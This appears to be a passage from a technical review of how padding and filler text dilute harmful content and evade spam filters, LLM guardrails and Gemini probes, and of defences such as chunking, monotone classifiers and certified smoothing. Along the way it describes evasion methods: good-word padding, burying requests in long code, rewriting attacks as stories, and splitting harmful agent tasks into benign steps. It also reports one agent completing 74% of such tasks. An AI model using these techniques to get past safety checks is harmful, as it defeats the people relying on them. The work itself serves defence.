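Recall will be the same along each diagonal from top left to bottom right if only the share of harmful text matters, and the same along each row if only the amount matters. Blank filler is another way to test the effect of length. *Prompt Minimization* cites work from 2025 in which large numbers of whitespace tokens lowered language models' accuracy, even though whitespace contains nothing to distract the model.

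Every harmful mixture also needs a control that replaces the target with a harmless passage of the same length. Otherwise, any flag on the mixture may come from the filler or the join between passages. If 20% of the controls are flagged, and the same filler would trigger a flag whatever the target, then a recall of 60% means that the classifier detected only half of the targets, since (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

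Chen and colleagues screened the filler to remove harmful text, but this also removed harmless text that guardrails tend to flag. Their false-positive rates may therefore be lower than an operator would see. Human screening would avoid this bias but would be expensive.

People should check the label of the finished mixture as well as the labels of its parts. For example, a threat may no longer count as one if the next paragraph shows that it is a line from a play. Asthana and colleagues found that even small edits within a passage often change the correct label. Mixing usually makes fewer labels wrong, but it may still make some wrong.

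The false-positive rate has to be the same in all the conditions compared. Otherwise, part of a drop in recall may occur because the classifier flags long texts less often, whether or not they are harmful, as with Qwen3Guard-Stream. The researcher can set a separate threshold for each length, using one set of harmless mixtures to choose it and another to check it. She should also report recall at the threshold the operator uses, because that recall reflects the protection users get.

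Test material should come from collections not used in training, because with a random split a classifier can benefit from recognising which collection a text came from. All versions of a source text should also be on the same side of the split, a rule Asthana and colleagues followed.

Average recall doesn't show whether a classifier misses the same targets every time or different ones in different fillers. Suppose a researcher puts each target into ten different fillers and average recall is 90%. About 65% of the targets will be missed at least once if the misses are independent (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), but only 10% if the same targets are missed every time. A report should therefore include the share of targets missed in at least one version, along with the number of versions tried, because that share usually rises with more versions.

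### How many documents are enough?

For a recall of p measured on n independent documents, the usual 95% margin of error is

E = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Solving for n with p = 0.5 and E = 0.05 gives

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2

so each condition needs 385 documents. A recall of 50% is the least favourable case, and the same number gives a margin of 3 points at 90%.

Combining the nine cells of the table with three positions, three numbers of fragments and three genres gives 243 conditions, which require 93,555 harmful documents. An experiment can use fewer documents by picking the settings for each one at random and estimating the average effect of each factor from the whole collection, but it then gives less precise information about particular combinations.

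The documents must also be independent. If a researcher makes 385 mixtures by putting each of 77 targets into five fillers, and verdicts on mixtures with the same target have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 385 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 128. The margin of error grows from 5 points to nearly 9.

Comparing two conditions on separate sets of documents is less precise than measuring one. With 385 documents in each, the margin for the difference is about 7 points. Using the same targets in both conditions reduces that margin. If changing the filler loses 7% of the targets and gains 2%, the difference is 5 points, with a margin of about 3.

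These calculations show how precise some of the earlier results are. Chen and colleagues' main test has about 1,100 different harmful targets at each length, enough for a margin of error of 3 points per guardrail. Their comparison of conversation, code and Chinese text used 800 targets, half of them harmful, spread over eight lengths. With about 50 harmful targets per length, the margin for a single guardrail is up to 14 points. Averaging six guardrails reduces this somewhat, and because every filler was tested with the same targets, the comparison between fillers is more reliable than the figure for each one.

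The formula works poorly when recall is close to 0% or 100%. It gives a margin of zero for a classifier that misses none of 385 targets, but the true miss rate could still be almost 0.8%. Su and colleagues cite a more general warning from 2025 that standard error bars can be misleading when a benchmark has only a few hundred items. Exact methods for proportions are safer in these cases.

### One path among many

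A response curve covers only one kind of filler, added in one order. Just 20 candidate filler passages allow more than a million selections, most of which can be added in many orders. Similar choices of filler and order may give very different results, as when Chen and colleagues hid the same targets in conversation and in code.

Fixed mixtures also don't measure how well a classifier resists an opponent who adapts. If a classifier catches 95% of targets in randomly chosen filler, a spammer who tries 50 independent fillers has a 92% chance of getting at least one message through, and he can then reuse that version. Lowd and Meek's spammer gained a similar advantage by sending test messages, which produced much shorter lists of good words than guessing did.

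Making a filter give some wrong verdicts on purpose wouldn't stop an attacker for long. Lowd and Meek point out that he could repeat his test messages and average the verdicts. If the filter made its deliberate errors mainly near the decision boundary, he could even tell from the inconsistent verdicts that a message was close to it.

An adaptive opponent is limited by how many test messages he can reasonably send. According to Lowd and Meek, sending 100,000 test emails is reasonable to get 10 million through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. An evaluation against such an opponent should therefore state how many queries he may make and report the classifier's recall after he has used them.

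## Does scoring each passage separately solve the problem?

Filler hides a target because the classifier pools the two. One remedy is to split the document into passages, classify each one, and flag the document if any passage scores above the threshold. The 200 words about watches then get their own score, regardless of the length of the newspaper article that follows. This method suits only tasks where one matching passage is enough to flag the whole document. It also assumes that the splits fall in sensible places and that at least one passage is harmful by itself.

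### Training without passage labels

In most training sets, each label applies to a whole document. A user who reports the watch email as spam doesn't mark which sentences made it spam. If a programmer copied the label onto both halves, the filter would learn to treat reports of floods as spam.

Multi-instance learning gets around this by treating the document as a bag of passages and learning only from the bag's label. Jorgensen and colleagues applied it to good-word attacks under the standard assumption. Logistic regression gives each part i a probability pᵢ of being spam. The email is legitimate only if every part is, so

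P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Training adjusts the word weights to make P high for spam emails and low for legitimate ones. How much a single email changes each part's score follows from the formula. If zᵢ is the log-odds of part i, the training step pushes zᵢ in proportion to

−pᵢ for a legitimate email, and pᵢ(1 − P)/P for a spam email

A legitimate email therefore lowers the score of every part. A spam email raises every score, but mostly those of the parts that already look like spam. Suppose the advertisement has a probability of 0.6 and the article 0.2. Then P is 0.68, and the upward pushes on their scores are 0.28 and 0.09. Legitimate emails also contain similar articles, and push their scores back down, but rarely contain advertisements for watches. Over thousands of emails, the filter learns which half was the spam without needing labels for the separate parts.

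### Four ways to split an email

The 2008 study compared four splits. Split-half cuts the email in the middle. Split-term ignores position and sorts the words into three groups (typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail, and neutral) by the weight

weight(w) = P(w | spam) / [P(w | spam) + P(w | legit)]

With the invented frequencies used earlier for naive Bayes, "watches" has a weight of 0.95 and "flood" 0.2. The other two splits work on the list of numbers recording how prominent each word is in the email. Split-projection separates the component that points towards a typical spam email from the one towards a typical legitimate email. Split-subtraction subtracts the average spam email and the average legitimate email in turn.

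Jorgensen and colleagues sorted 36,674 emails by date into eleven groups, trained each filter on one group and tested it on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in the test groups. They set the threshold so that 90% of flagged emails were spam. The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes each filter still caught the unpadded half of the spam as often as before.

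| Filter | Recall, no padding | Recall, half the spam padded with 500 words | Estimated recall on the padded half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| Support vector machine | 98% | 53% | 8% |
| Logistic regression | 99% | 57% | 15% |
| Split-subtraction | 97% | 57% | 16% |
| Split-projection | 94% | 61% | 28% |
| Split-half | 97% | 67% | 37% |
| Split-term | 96% | 93% | 89% |

Split-term performed by far the best, but it doesn't score passages. It puts the suspicious words from the whole email in one group and the added good words in another, so the good words can't cancel the suspicious ones. When the researchers used the same learning method without a split, it behaved almost exactly like logistic regression, so the improvement came from the split. They also tried keeping only the suspicious words. Padding then had no effect, but recall never rose above 76%, because words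 typical of legitimate mail are useful evidence on ordinary email.

Split-half is the only one of the four methods that cuts the email into passages. One weakness is that a spammer can add enough text to spill into both halves. If 600 good words follow a 200-word advertisement, the email splits at word 400, and half of the first part is padding. Split-half's recall began to fall noticeably only after the first 50 added words, and the researchers believe this spilling caused the drop.

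The spammer can also scatter the padding. When Jorgensen and colleagues put three good words before and after every six words of the message, split-half's recall fell to 51%, so it missed nearly all of the padded spam. They suggest that a spammer could keep the advertisement legible by arranging the good words in a visual pattern. Scattering the padding made no difference to the other splits, which ignore word order.

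A spammer who knew all the good words that a filter counted could do more damage. When the researchers added all of those words to every spam email, the ordinary filters caught 6% of spam or less. Split-term still caught 74%, but about a quarter of the emails it flagged were legitimate, and the researchers considered every filter defeated for practical purposes.

Another filter in the study was partly protected by accident, because it kept only the first 2,500 bytes of each message and so cut off much of the padding at the end. When the researchers raised the limit to 10,000 bytes, its recall under the heaviest attack fell to 63%.

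### Cutting long inputs into chunks

Chen and colleagues tested a simpler method on current guardrails that needs no new training. They split each input into chunks of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words, gave each chunk to the guardrail separately, and called the whole input unsafe if the guardrail flagged any chunk. The table shows the average for six guardrails on inputs of 32,768 words. The recall figures for chunks are estimates from the other two columns.

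| Chunk size | Number of chunks | F1 | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 1 | 0.40 | 16% | 29% |
| 512 words | 64 | 0.78 | 35% | about 79% |
| 256 words | 128 | 0.78 | 45% | about 85% |
| 128 words | 256 | 0.77 | 58% | about 90% |
| 64 words | 512 | 0.76 | 75% | about 95% |

Chunking recovers most of the recall that the guardrails lost through dilution. F1 nearly doubles, and it is about the same at all four chunk sizes. But a classifier can have a high F1 on this test and still flag many harmless inputs, because about 58% of the inputs are harmful and a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.73. With 64-word chunks, the guardrails flag three quarters of the harmless inputs.

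The false alarms are surprising because no guardrail flagged any piece of the filler when it was screened. Some probably occur because cutting the filler into passages removes context. A full paragraph about a siege may be plainly historical, while 64 words from the middle describe only the killing. Unscreened natural text might cause even more false alarms.

### Choosing the method by length

For inputs of 256 words, chunking gave no improvement on average. Chen and colleagues therefore built a routing table for each guardrail. It lists the best setting for prompts and for responses at each of eight lengths, and that setting can be to do nothing. They chose the settings on 70% of the target passages and tested them on the rest. The guardrail first judges the whole input, and a verdict of "unsafe" is final. Otherwise, the program looks up the setting for that length and runs the guardrail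 again with it.

Routed chunking raised the average score on five sets of long inputs from 62 to 84 out of 100, measured by F1 on three sets and recall on two. Two Nemotron guardrails gained about 40 points each, Qwen3Guard gained 2, and PolyGuard, which was already good at long inputs, gained nothing. Routing itself contributed little, since a single fixed chunk setting already averaged 82.

With chunking, recall on many-shot jailbreaks rose from 74% to 100%. Chunking is especially well suited to detecting this attack because the harmful examples are spread across many chunks, which gives the guardrail many chances to flag one. The test set also contained no harmless inputs, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100% too.

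On the main test, routed chunking raised the false-positive rate from 17% to 29%, but on one set of long responses the rate fell slightly, from 25% to 24%. The fall probably came from fewer unreadable answers, which count as false alarms on harmless inputs. More accurate classification can't explain it, because the program never reverses an "unsafe" verdict. A guardrail that answers in the wrong format when given 16,000 words may use the right format when given 256, so chunking can remove these errors while adding real false alarms.

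Checking the text in chunks as well as whole made the guardrails process 1.4 times as many tokens on the shortest inputs and 2.9 times as many on the longest, partly because each chunk needs its own copy of the guardrail's instructions. The delay may grow less than the token count, since a computer can process many chunks at once.

### Sharpening attention instead

The same study also tested a method that keeps the document whole. In attention heads that favour target passages over filler, the method divides the attention scores by a temperature below 1 before the softmax. If a target token's score is 2 points above a filler token's, its weight is normally e² (about 7.4) times as large. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap, which makes the weight e⁴ (about 55) times as large. This method doesn't require knowing where the target is, unlike the earlier experiment, which multiplied attention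 to the target directly.

With routing, sharpening raised the five-test average by 13 points, while chunking raised it by 22. Sharpening caused fewer false alarms than chunking on the main test (22%) and used at most 1.8 times the original number of tokens. But at 32,768 words, the best sharpened setting averaged an F1 of only 0.56. Sharpening multiplies the gaps between attention scores by a fixed factor, so enough filler can still dilute the target. It also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial guardrail don't have.

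With sharpening, the guardrail still processes all the passages together, which might help when the harm is spread across several. The study couldn't test this because each of its targets was harmful by itself.

### Gemini probes on very long prompts

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced the same trade-off with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones, which they built by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

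| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 88% | 0% |
| Highest exponential moving average | 1.7% | 14% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0% | 82% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 6.1% | 0.7% |

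The differences match what the pooling formulas predict. Attention within short windows kept both error rates low. Every probe used a threshold set on short prompts, so a separate threshold for long prompts might have improved some of the poor results.

Scoring a probe over a ten-token window also discards less context than splitting the text into 64-word chunks, because each token's activations can reflect everything before it. The guardrail in the chunking experiment processed only the words in each chunk.

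These figures come from the best of 100 training runs for each method, and results varied widely between runs. Doubling the number of MultiMax heads raised the false-positive rate from 8% to 82%, so any single row warrants caution. The probe trained on long prompts shows that the right training data can make up for a vulnerable pooling rule, although it took 22 times the resources to train.

### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

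A cascade uses a classifier that needs little compute on the easy cases and one that needs more on the rest. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one count as harmless, those that score above the upper one count as attacks, and Gemini classifies those in between.

A cascade in which the probe passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. This measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Passing more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse. The researchers estimate that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, though the margins of error are wide and overlap for most settings.

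A cascade can correct the probe only when the probe's score is uncertain. If the probe uses mean pooling, a harmful request buried in a million tokens of code will probably score like harmless code, and Flash will never receive it. The first stage therefore needs a pooling rule that can detect a short harmful passage in a long input, even if the second stage is excellent.

Neither windows nor the cascade helped much against attackers who rewrite the request itself. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each short attack into a story in which the request arose naturally, and another program checked that the model's reply was still harmful. The windowed probe missed 9% of the original attacks and 42% of the stories. Flash missed 21% of the stories. One probe missed only 4%, but it flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

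Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Each of their attack stories came from a single attempt, without feedback from the probe. An earlier version with repeated attempts and feedback worked about as well, so the attack takes only modest effort. Scoring each passage separately can't be expected to help, because the stories change the wording that the classifier relies on rather than burying a recognisable request under filler.

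### When no passage is harmful alone

The main objection to separate scoring is that a classifier can judge every comment correctly and still let through a thread like the one about the woman whose back door doesn't lock.

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 tasks of this kind for computer-use agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files. Each task divides a harmful goal, such as stealing passwords or installing a backdoor, into steps that resemble routine debugging or maintenance. One agent, Claude Code running Qwen3-Coder, carried out the harmful goal in 74% of the tasks, according to an automated judge.

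The researchers gave four guardrails the description of the first step, then of the first two steps, and so on. The table shows how often three of the guardrails returned "unsafe".

| Guardrail | First step | First two steps | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 22% | 27% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 2% | 5% | 11% | 17% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 1% | 4% | 10% | 16% |

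Joining the steps helped a great deal, but Llama Guard 3 still missed 73% of the complete tasks. The larger version of Qwen3Guard did no better than the small one. Feng and colleagues suggest that the training data, which presumably contained few such tasks, matters more here than model size.

The rise from 4% to 27% is weaker evidence of joint understanding than it seems. A longer description gives the guardrail more chances to flag something, and a later step may be suspicious by itself. If a task had four steps and the guardrail had an independent 4% chance of flagging each, separate scoring would catch 15% of such tasks. Verdicts on the later steps alone would settle the question, but the study doesn't report them. It also gives no false-positive rate for harmless tasks, so some of the increase may come from the guardrail flagging long technical instructions more often, whether or not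 they are harmful.

By contrast, harmless filler lowered Llama Guard 3's recall in tests by Chen and colleagues. Splitting every input into separately scored passages helps this guardrail detect harmful requests diluted with filler, but it also removes evidence needed to detect harmful tasks divided into steps.

### Three ways to restore context

Overlapping windows help when a cut splits a harmful passage. With a cut every 256 words, a randomly placed 100-word passage has a 39% chance of being split. If a new 256-word window starts every 128 words instead, any passage of up to 128 words lies complete in at least one window. This doubles the text to process and adds some false alarms. It also doesn't help the classifier connect two related remarks 3,000 words apart.

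Another approach scores short segments separately and then combines the scores of neighbours. Simons and Skillicorn (2020), in *A Bootstrapped Model to Detect Abuse and Intent in White Supremacist Corpora*, wanted to help intelligence analysts find authors who might turn to violence. Abuse alone is common on extremist forums, and most statements of intent are innocent, so they looked for the two together. Their program gives each segment, usually a sentence, an abuse score a and an intent score b between 0 and 1. It then takes the highest of each in every run of three segments:

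document score = maxₜ [max(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₂) × max(bₜ, bₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₂)]

Suppose a writer calls the mayor vermin in one sentence, which scores 0.9 for abuse and 0.1 for intent. In the next, the writer says he is going to the mayor's house tonight, which scores 0.1 for abuse and 0.9 for intent. The product of the two scores is 0.09 for each sentence, but multiplying the highest abuse score by the highest intent score across both sentences gives 0.81. Taking the maximum of the separate products would miss the connection between the sentences.

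The rule needs little computation, since the program processes each sentence only once. But someone has to name the ingredients in advance, and the rule checks only that they are near each other. If the second sentence announced a trip to buy a birthday present, the score would still be 0.81. If the visit to the mayor came ten sentences later, the score would be low. Simons and Skillicorn found over 80% agreement between their intent scores and human volunteers, but they don't compare this way of scoring documents with any other.

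The third option is to add a second classifier that processes the whole text. It can in principle connect passages at any distance, and it can identify an alarming line as part of a play. The routed version of chunking already includes such a classifier, because the guardrail processes the whole input first. Dilution makes a whole-text classifier unreliable on its own, but it can complement chunk scoring.

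If either of the two readers can flag a document, the pair catches more, but their false alarms add up. If the second reader must confirm what the first one flags, there are fewer false alarms, but the second reader never sees a document whose passages all looked harmless to the first. An operator could also send the second reader documents in which several passages have middling scores. This might catch the thread about the woman, if each comment seemed at least slightly odd by itself.

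### What an operator has to choose between

Suppose a service receives 10,000 long documents a day and ten of them contain a harmful passage. At the average rates that Chen and colleagues measured for six guardrails, judging each document whole would catch about five of the ten and raise about 1,700 false alarms. Routed chunking would catch about eight and raise about 2,900 false alarms, and for most lengths it would have to process two to three times as much text.

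Real traffic should produce fewer false alarms with either method, because some of the harmless test passages come from benchmarks that were designed to sound dangerous. Which method is better still depends on what the service does with flagged documents. An extra 1,200 flags a day may be acceptable if the service only sends those documents to a better model for a second look, but probably not if it deletes them.

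If the ten harmful documents instead resemble the AgentHazard tasks, smaller chunks would mostly add false alarms, and the money would be better spent on a model that can follow a long document from beginning to end. Few operators know in advance which kind of harmful document they will receive. Using both methods covers more cases, but the operator then pays for both and has to handle false alarms from each.

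## Can a classifier be made so that added text cannot lower its score?

Padding a spam email with words common in legitimate email lowers its spam score because those words have negative weights. If a filter had no negative weights, no amount of added text could lower the score. A classifier is monotone, in this sense, if adding text never lowers its score.

### Removing the negative weights

Suppose each feature xᵢ in a linear filter is 1 if word i occurs in the email and 0 if it doesn't. Adding text can turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0, so the new value x′ᵢ is at least xᵢ. If no weight is negative, then

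z′ − z = w₁(x′₁ − x₁) + … + wₙ(x′ₙ − xₙ) ≥ 0

because every term multiplies two numbers that are zero or more. In the watch email, "flood", "river" and "council" would each have a weight of zero instead of −1.4, and the score would stay at the 3.0 that "watches" contributes.

The constant b must be negative, or the filter would flag every email. To train such a filter, a program adjusts the weights as usual and resets any negative weight to zero after each step. Legitimate emails still matter in training because they keep down the weights of words that are also common in ordinary mail and help set the constant.

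The proof requires features that can't shrink when text is added. Word counts meet this condition, but word frequencies don't. If "watches" makes up 4 of 200 words, adding a 200-word article that doesn't contain it halves its frequency from 2% to 1%. A feature for the phrase "cheap watches" disappears if the spammer puts another word between the two. A filter that processes only the first 400 words can lose any feature that added text pushes past that limit.

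### A spam filter without good words

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested this idea on two public email collections, from 2006 and 2007. They trained an ordinary logistic regression filter and a non-negative one on each, using the presence or absence of the 10,000 most common words. The simulated spammer knew every weight and added the words whose weights were most negative.

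| Filter | Accuracy, no attack | Precision | Recall | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 97.4% | 99.3% | 0%, after 7 added words |
| 2006, non-negative | 82.6% | 91.2% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0%, after 4 added words |
| 2007, non-negative | 93.6% | 96.2% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

Precision is the fraction of flagged emails that are spam. The non-negative filters' recall is the same under attack because of the proof.

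If a spammer can pad messages this well, the 2006 non-negative filter catches more spam than the ordinary filter once about 17% of spam is padded. The 2007 filters do so once about 6% is padded.

The increase in false alarms is harder to accept. If the test emails had the same mix of spam and legitimate mail as the full collections, the precision and recall figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from roughly 5% to 15% on the 2006 emails, and from well under 1% to about 7% on the 2007 emails. When a legitimate email mentions a price and a free offer, mentions of a colleague and a meeting can no longer lower its spam score.

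The 2006 non-negative filter had higher precision and recall than Jorgensen and colleagues' best filter did under the heaviest attack, but the two teams split the emails and set their thresholds differently, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

Fleshman and colleagues suggest limiting this drawback by running the ordinary filter in normal conditions and switching to the non-negative one during an attack. They propose switching when the non-negative model's confidence drops, since it was much lower under attack. They did not test the combination, and a spammer who knew about it would try to avoid triggering the switch.

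The guarantee also covers only added text. A spammer who writes "w4tches" instead of "watches" removes the feature for "watches", and the score falls. Fleshman and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that forcing spammers to rewrite their messages is worthwhile because it takes more work than pasting in extra words.

### Long harmless documents

If a monotone classifier flags one harmless email in a thread, it will also flag the whole thread, whatever the other emails contain. A classifier that sums non-negative weights can flag a thread even when every email in it would pass separately.

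Suppose a filter gives a weight of 0.6 to each of 20 words, such as "free", "winner" and "guarantee", and flags any text that scores at least 3. Any five different words from the list are enough to get a text flagged. If each word independently has a 3% chance of occurring in a harmless email, the filter flags about 0.03% of these emails when it scores them one at a time. In a thread of ten such emails, each word has a 26% chance of occurring at least once, and the filter flags 63% of threads. It flags more than 99.9% of threads with thirty emails.

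Raising the threshold for longer texts would prevent these false alarms, but it would also remove the guarantee against padding, because a spammer could raise the threshold by adding text. If the threshold for a thirty-email thread were 10, a spam email scoring 4 would pass if the spammer padded it to that length with words of zero weight.

Monotonicity is also a fault when added text should lower the score. This can happen when the classifier judges whether most of a document is of a certain kind, or when a later paragraph shows that a threat is a line from a play.

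### Monotone neural networks

The proof extends to a neural network if every layer is monotone, meaning that raising a layer's inputs never lowers its outputs. Raising the network's inputs then cannot lower the final score. A layer is monotone if it has non-negative weights and applies a non-decreasing function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) cites classic results showing that networks with non-negative weights and monotone functions between the layers can approximate any monotone function. The constraint therefore rules out tasks where raising an input should lower the score, but it still allows complicated tasks.

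Fleshman and colleagues say that constraining only the final layer's weights to be non-negative is enough, as long as its inputs are also non-negative. The final layer then can't subtract anything, but an earlier layer could still compute a function such as max(0, 5 − x), which shrinks as x grows. Their main example, a malware detector called MalConv, largely avoids this problem because it takes the maximum of each internal value over the whole file, and the final layer can't lower the score when those maximums rise.

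Adding a section of harmless-looking bytes got 95.4% of malicious files past the ordinary MalConv, but only 0.6% past the constrained version. The remaining failures came from the special padding value that MalConv uses to fill the unused space after each file. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network had learned to treat padding as a slight sign of malware. The added section replaced some of the padding and lowered the score, and random bytes had the same effect. The proposed fix is simply to prevent the padding value from contributing to the score.

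A non-negative constraint is not enough for a classifier with competing outputs. Even if added text can't lower a guardrail's "unsafe" score, it can raise the "safe" score above it. Fleshman and colleagues cite a 2015 proof that a non-negative network ending in a softmax is equivalent to some unconstrained network, so the constraint achieves nothing there. A guardrail would have to compare its "unsafe" score with a fixed threshold instead.

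Attention is a further obstacle, because new tokens take weight from the old ones. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* reports that monotonicity can be enforced in selected parts of a transformer and makes the model more robust. But if only some parts are monotone, the final score can still fall when somebody adds text.

Probes on GPT-style models can have a weaker guarantee, because later text doesn't change the activations of earlier tokens. If a probe's score is the highest score of any token or window, appending text cannot lower it, though text placed before the target still can. Scoring passages separately and taking the maximum extends the guarantee to text added on either side, provided the added text doesn't change where the passages are split.

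### Voting on random samples

Rusert and Srinivasan's Sample Shielding classifies random samples of a text and takes a majority vote. It does not guarantee that added text cannot lower the score, but it works with any existing classifier. It is suited to defending against attacks that depend on a combination of a few words. If an attack needs three altered words, a sample of 30% of the words contains all three only about 2.7% of the time.

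The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the defence and ran it on their own copy of the classifier. In one test, using a BERT model for film reviews, the altered reviews reduced accuracy on the attacker's copy to between 18% and 34%, depending on the attack. When the website drew new samples from the same reviews, accuracy was 80% to 84%.

Much of this recovery probably comes from the attackers' stopping rule. They stopped editing a text as soon as it won a random vote, and a text that wins one vote by luck may lose the next. An attacker who kept editing until the text had won ten votes in a row might do considerably better, but the experiments didn't test this. They also used only 100 texts for each combination of classifier and dataset.

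Sampling doesn't help against dilution, because a random sample has, on average, the same share of target text as the whole. If a 10,000-word thread contains a 100-word abusive comment, each sample of 3,000 words will include about 30 words of the comment. The share is still 1%, and most of the comment's words are now missing. A classifier that misses the abuse in the whole thread will probably miss it in most samples too, and voting doesn't correct an error the classifier makes on most of the samples.

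### A guarantee for a few added words

A related method gives a mathematical guarantee, or certificate, that no attack within a stated limit can change the verdict. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) developed it for malware detection in *RS-Del*. A program makes many copies of the input, deletes each word (or byte) from each copy with probability p, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer. The researchers train the underlying classifier on inputs with similar deletions, because classifiers trained on complete inputs usually do badly on partial ones.

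Although the program only deletes words, the guarantee also covers insertions. Let q be the fraction of copies of a spam email that the classifier calls spam, and suppose the spammer adds k words. With probability pᵏ, the program deletes all of them, and what remains is an ordinary thinned copy of the original email. So the new fraction satisfies

q′ ≥ pᵏ × q

whichever words the spammer chose and wherever they went. The majority verdict can't change as long as pᵏ × q is above one half. If p = 0.9 and the classifier calls every copy of the original spam, six added words leave at least 53% of copies on the spam side. Seven leave at least 48%, which is no longer enough. In practice, the program has to estimate q from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

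*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to text classifiers with any number of classes. The table gives the median number of edits the guarantee covers, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one word.

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Accuracy with random deletion | Median guaranteed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
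| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The spam filter lost almost no accuracy even though it classified copies with 90% of the words deleted. Spam usually contains many signs of being spam, so a tenth of the words is often enough to identify it. A film review's verdict may depend on a single "not", which may be why accuracy fell further on film reviews. The filter's median guarantee of six edits is the most that a 90% deletion rate allows, so better training could not raise it.

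Each verdict in these tests required 1,000 copies, and calculating the guarantee took 4,000 more. Many other certificates don't cover added text. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, counts how many words differ between two texts of the same length, so its guarantee doesn't cover even one inserted word.

### Why the guarantee can't reach thousands of words

For a majority verdict to stay the same after 1,000 words are added, pᵏ must be at least one half with k = 1,000, so the program would have to delete about 99.93% of the words. A copy would then contain an average of 0.14 words from a 200-word advertisement. Most copies would contain none of its words, so the classifier could not detect the advertisement in them.

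The same calculation gives a general limit. If the original text has n words and each copy keeps m of them on average, the number of added words covered is at most about

k ≈ 0.69 × n / m

Even if one word per copy were enough to recognise the spam, the guarantee would only cover padding shorter than the original message. A classifier may still detect the spam with far more padding, but this method cannot prove that it will.

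Lowering the threshold for spam extends the guarantee, and RS-Del allows this when missing an attack is worse than a false alarm. If a filter flags any email for which at least 1% of copies look like spam, the limit at p = 0.9 rises from 6 added words to 43. But the filter would also flag a harmless email if at least 1% of its copies happened to look like spam.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) instead deletes a larger fraction of the words in longer texts, so that each copy keeps about the same number of words, except that short texts have a minimum deletion rate. Compared with earlier certified methods, the average number of edits covered by the guarantee rose by more than 50%, and accuracy fell by at most 2%. The paper also reports that the guarantee covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts. Judging by the spam results in *CERT-ED*, this corresponds to only about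 five more edits, because each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

This helps a long email withstand a short insertion, but in mixed texts the passage to be detected is often short and the surrounding text long. If each copy keeps 23 words and a 200-word advertisement sits in a 20,000-word document, the advertisement contributes on average less than a quarter of a word to each copy.

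RS-Del can also delete larger units, such as whole machine instructions. If the unit were a paragraph, adding a paragraph of any length would count as one insertion. But with a 90% deletion rate, a target confined to one paragraph would be missing from 90% of the copies, so the majority vote would label the document harmless even without padding. This version would suit only documents with evidence for the same verdict in many paragraphs.

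### Training on mixtures

Another option is to keep the classifier's design and add mixed texts to its training data. Retraining restored nearly all the recall that Lowd and Meek's spam filters had lost, though the spammer kept using the same list of words. In the most encouraging recent result for a neural classifier, Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the training data for their Gemini probes, which eliminated nearly all of the attention probe's misses on long attacks.

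The formula for attention pooling suggests how this could work. In the earlier example, if the target's attention score is d points above the filler's, the document stays above the threshold until it has 3eᵈ filler passages. Training on mixtures can increase d. To handle 1,000 filler passages, d must be about 5.8, and every tenfold increase in filler requires another 2.3 points. Training may push d beyond what the training examples need, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. A probe trained on documents of one length may therefore fail on documents ten times as long.

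The training set also needs harmless mixtures. If it contains thousands of advertisements joined to newspaper articles but no ordinary letters joined to such articles, a classifier can reduce its errors by treating newspaper text as a sign of spam. It could then have high recall on mixtures but raise many false alarms on forwarded articles. Lowd and Meek's filters had learned something similar about random dictionary words, and Redwood's injury classifier may have learned to reject the style of its contractors' rewrites.

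Other evidence also suggests that the benefits don't always transfer. Retraining on distractor sentences did little to protect Jia and Liang's question-answering program against slightly different ones. Huang and colleagues' *CERT-ED* paper cites two studies from 2020 in which training on one attack protected less well against attacks absent from training. Those studies mostly concern small edits. The Gemini result doesn't show whether the benefits transfer between fillers, because every long test prompt used program code as filler. The same probe might do worse with chatbot conversations, which hid targets best in Chen and colleagues' tests of guardrails.

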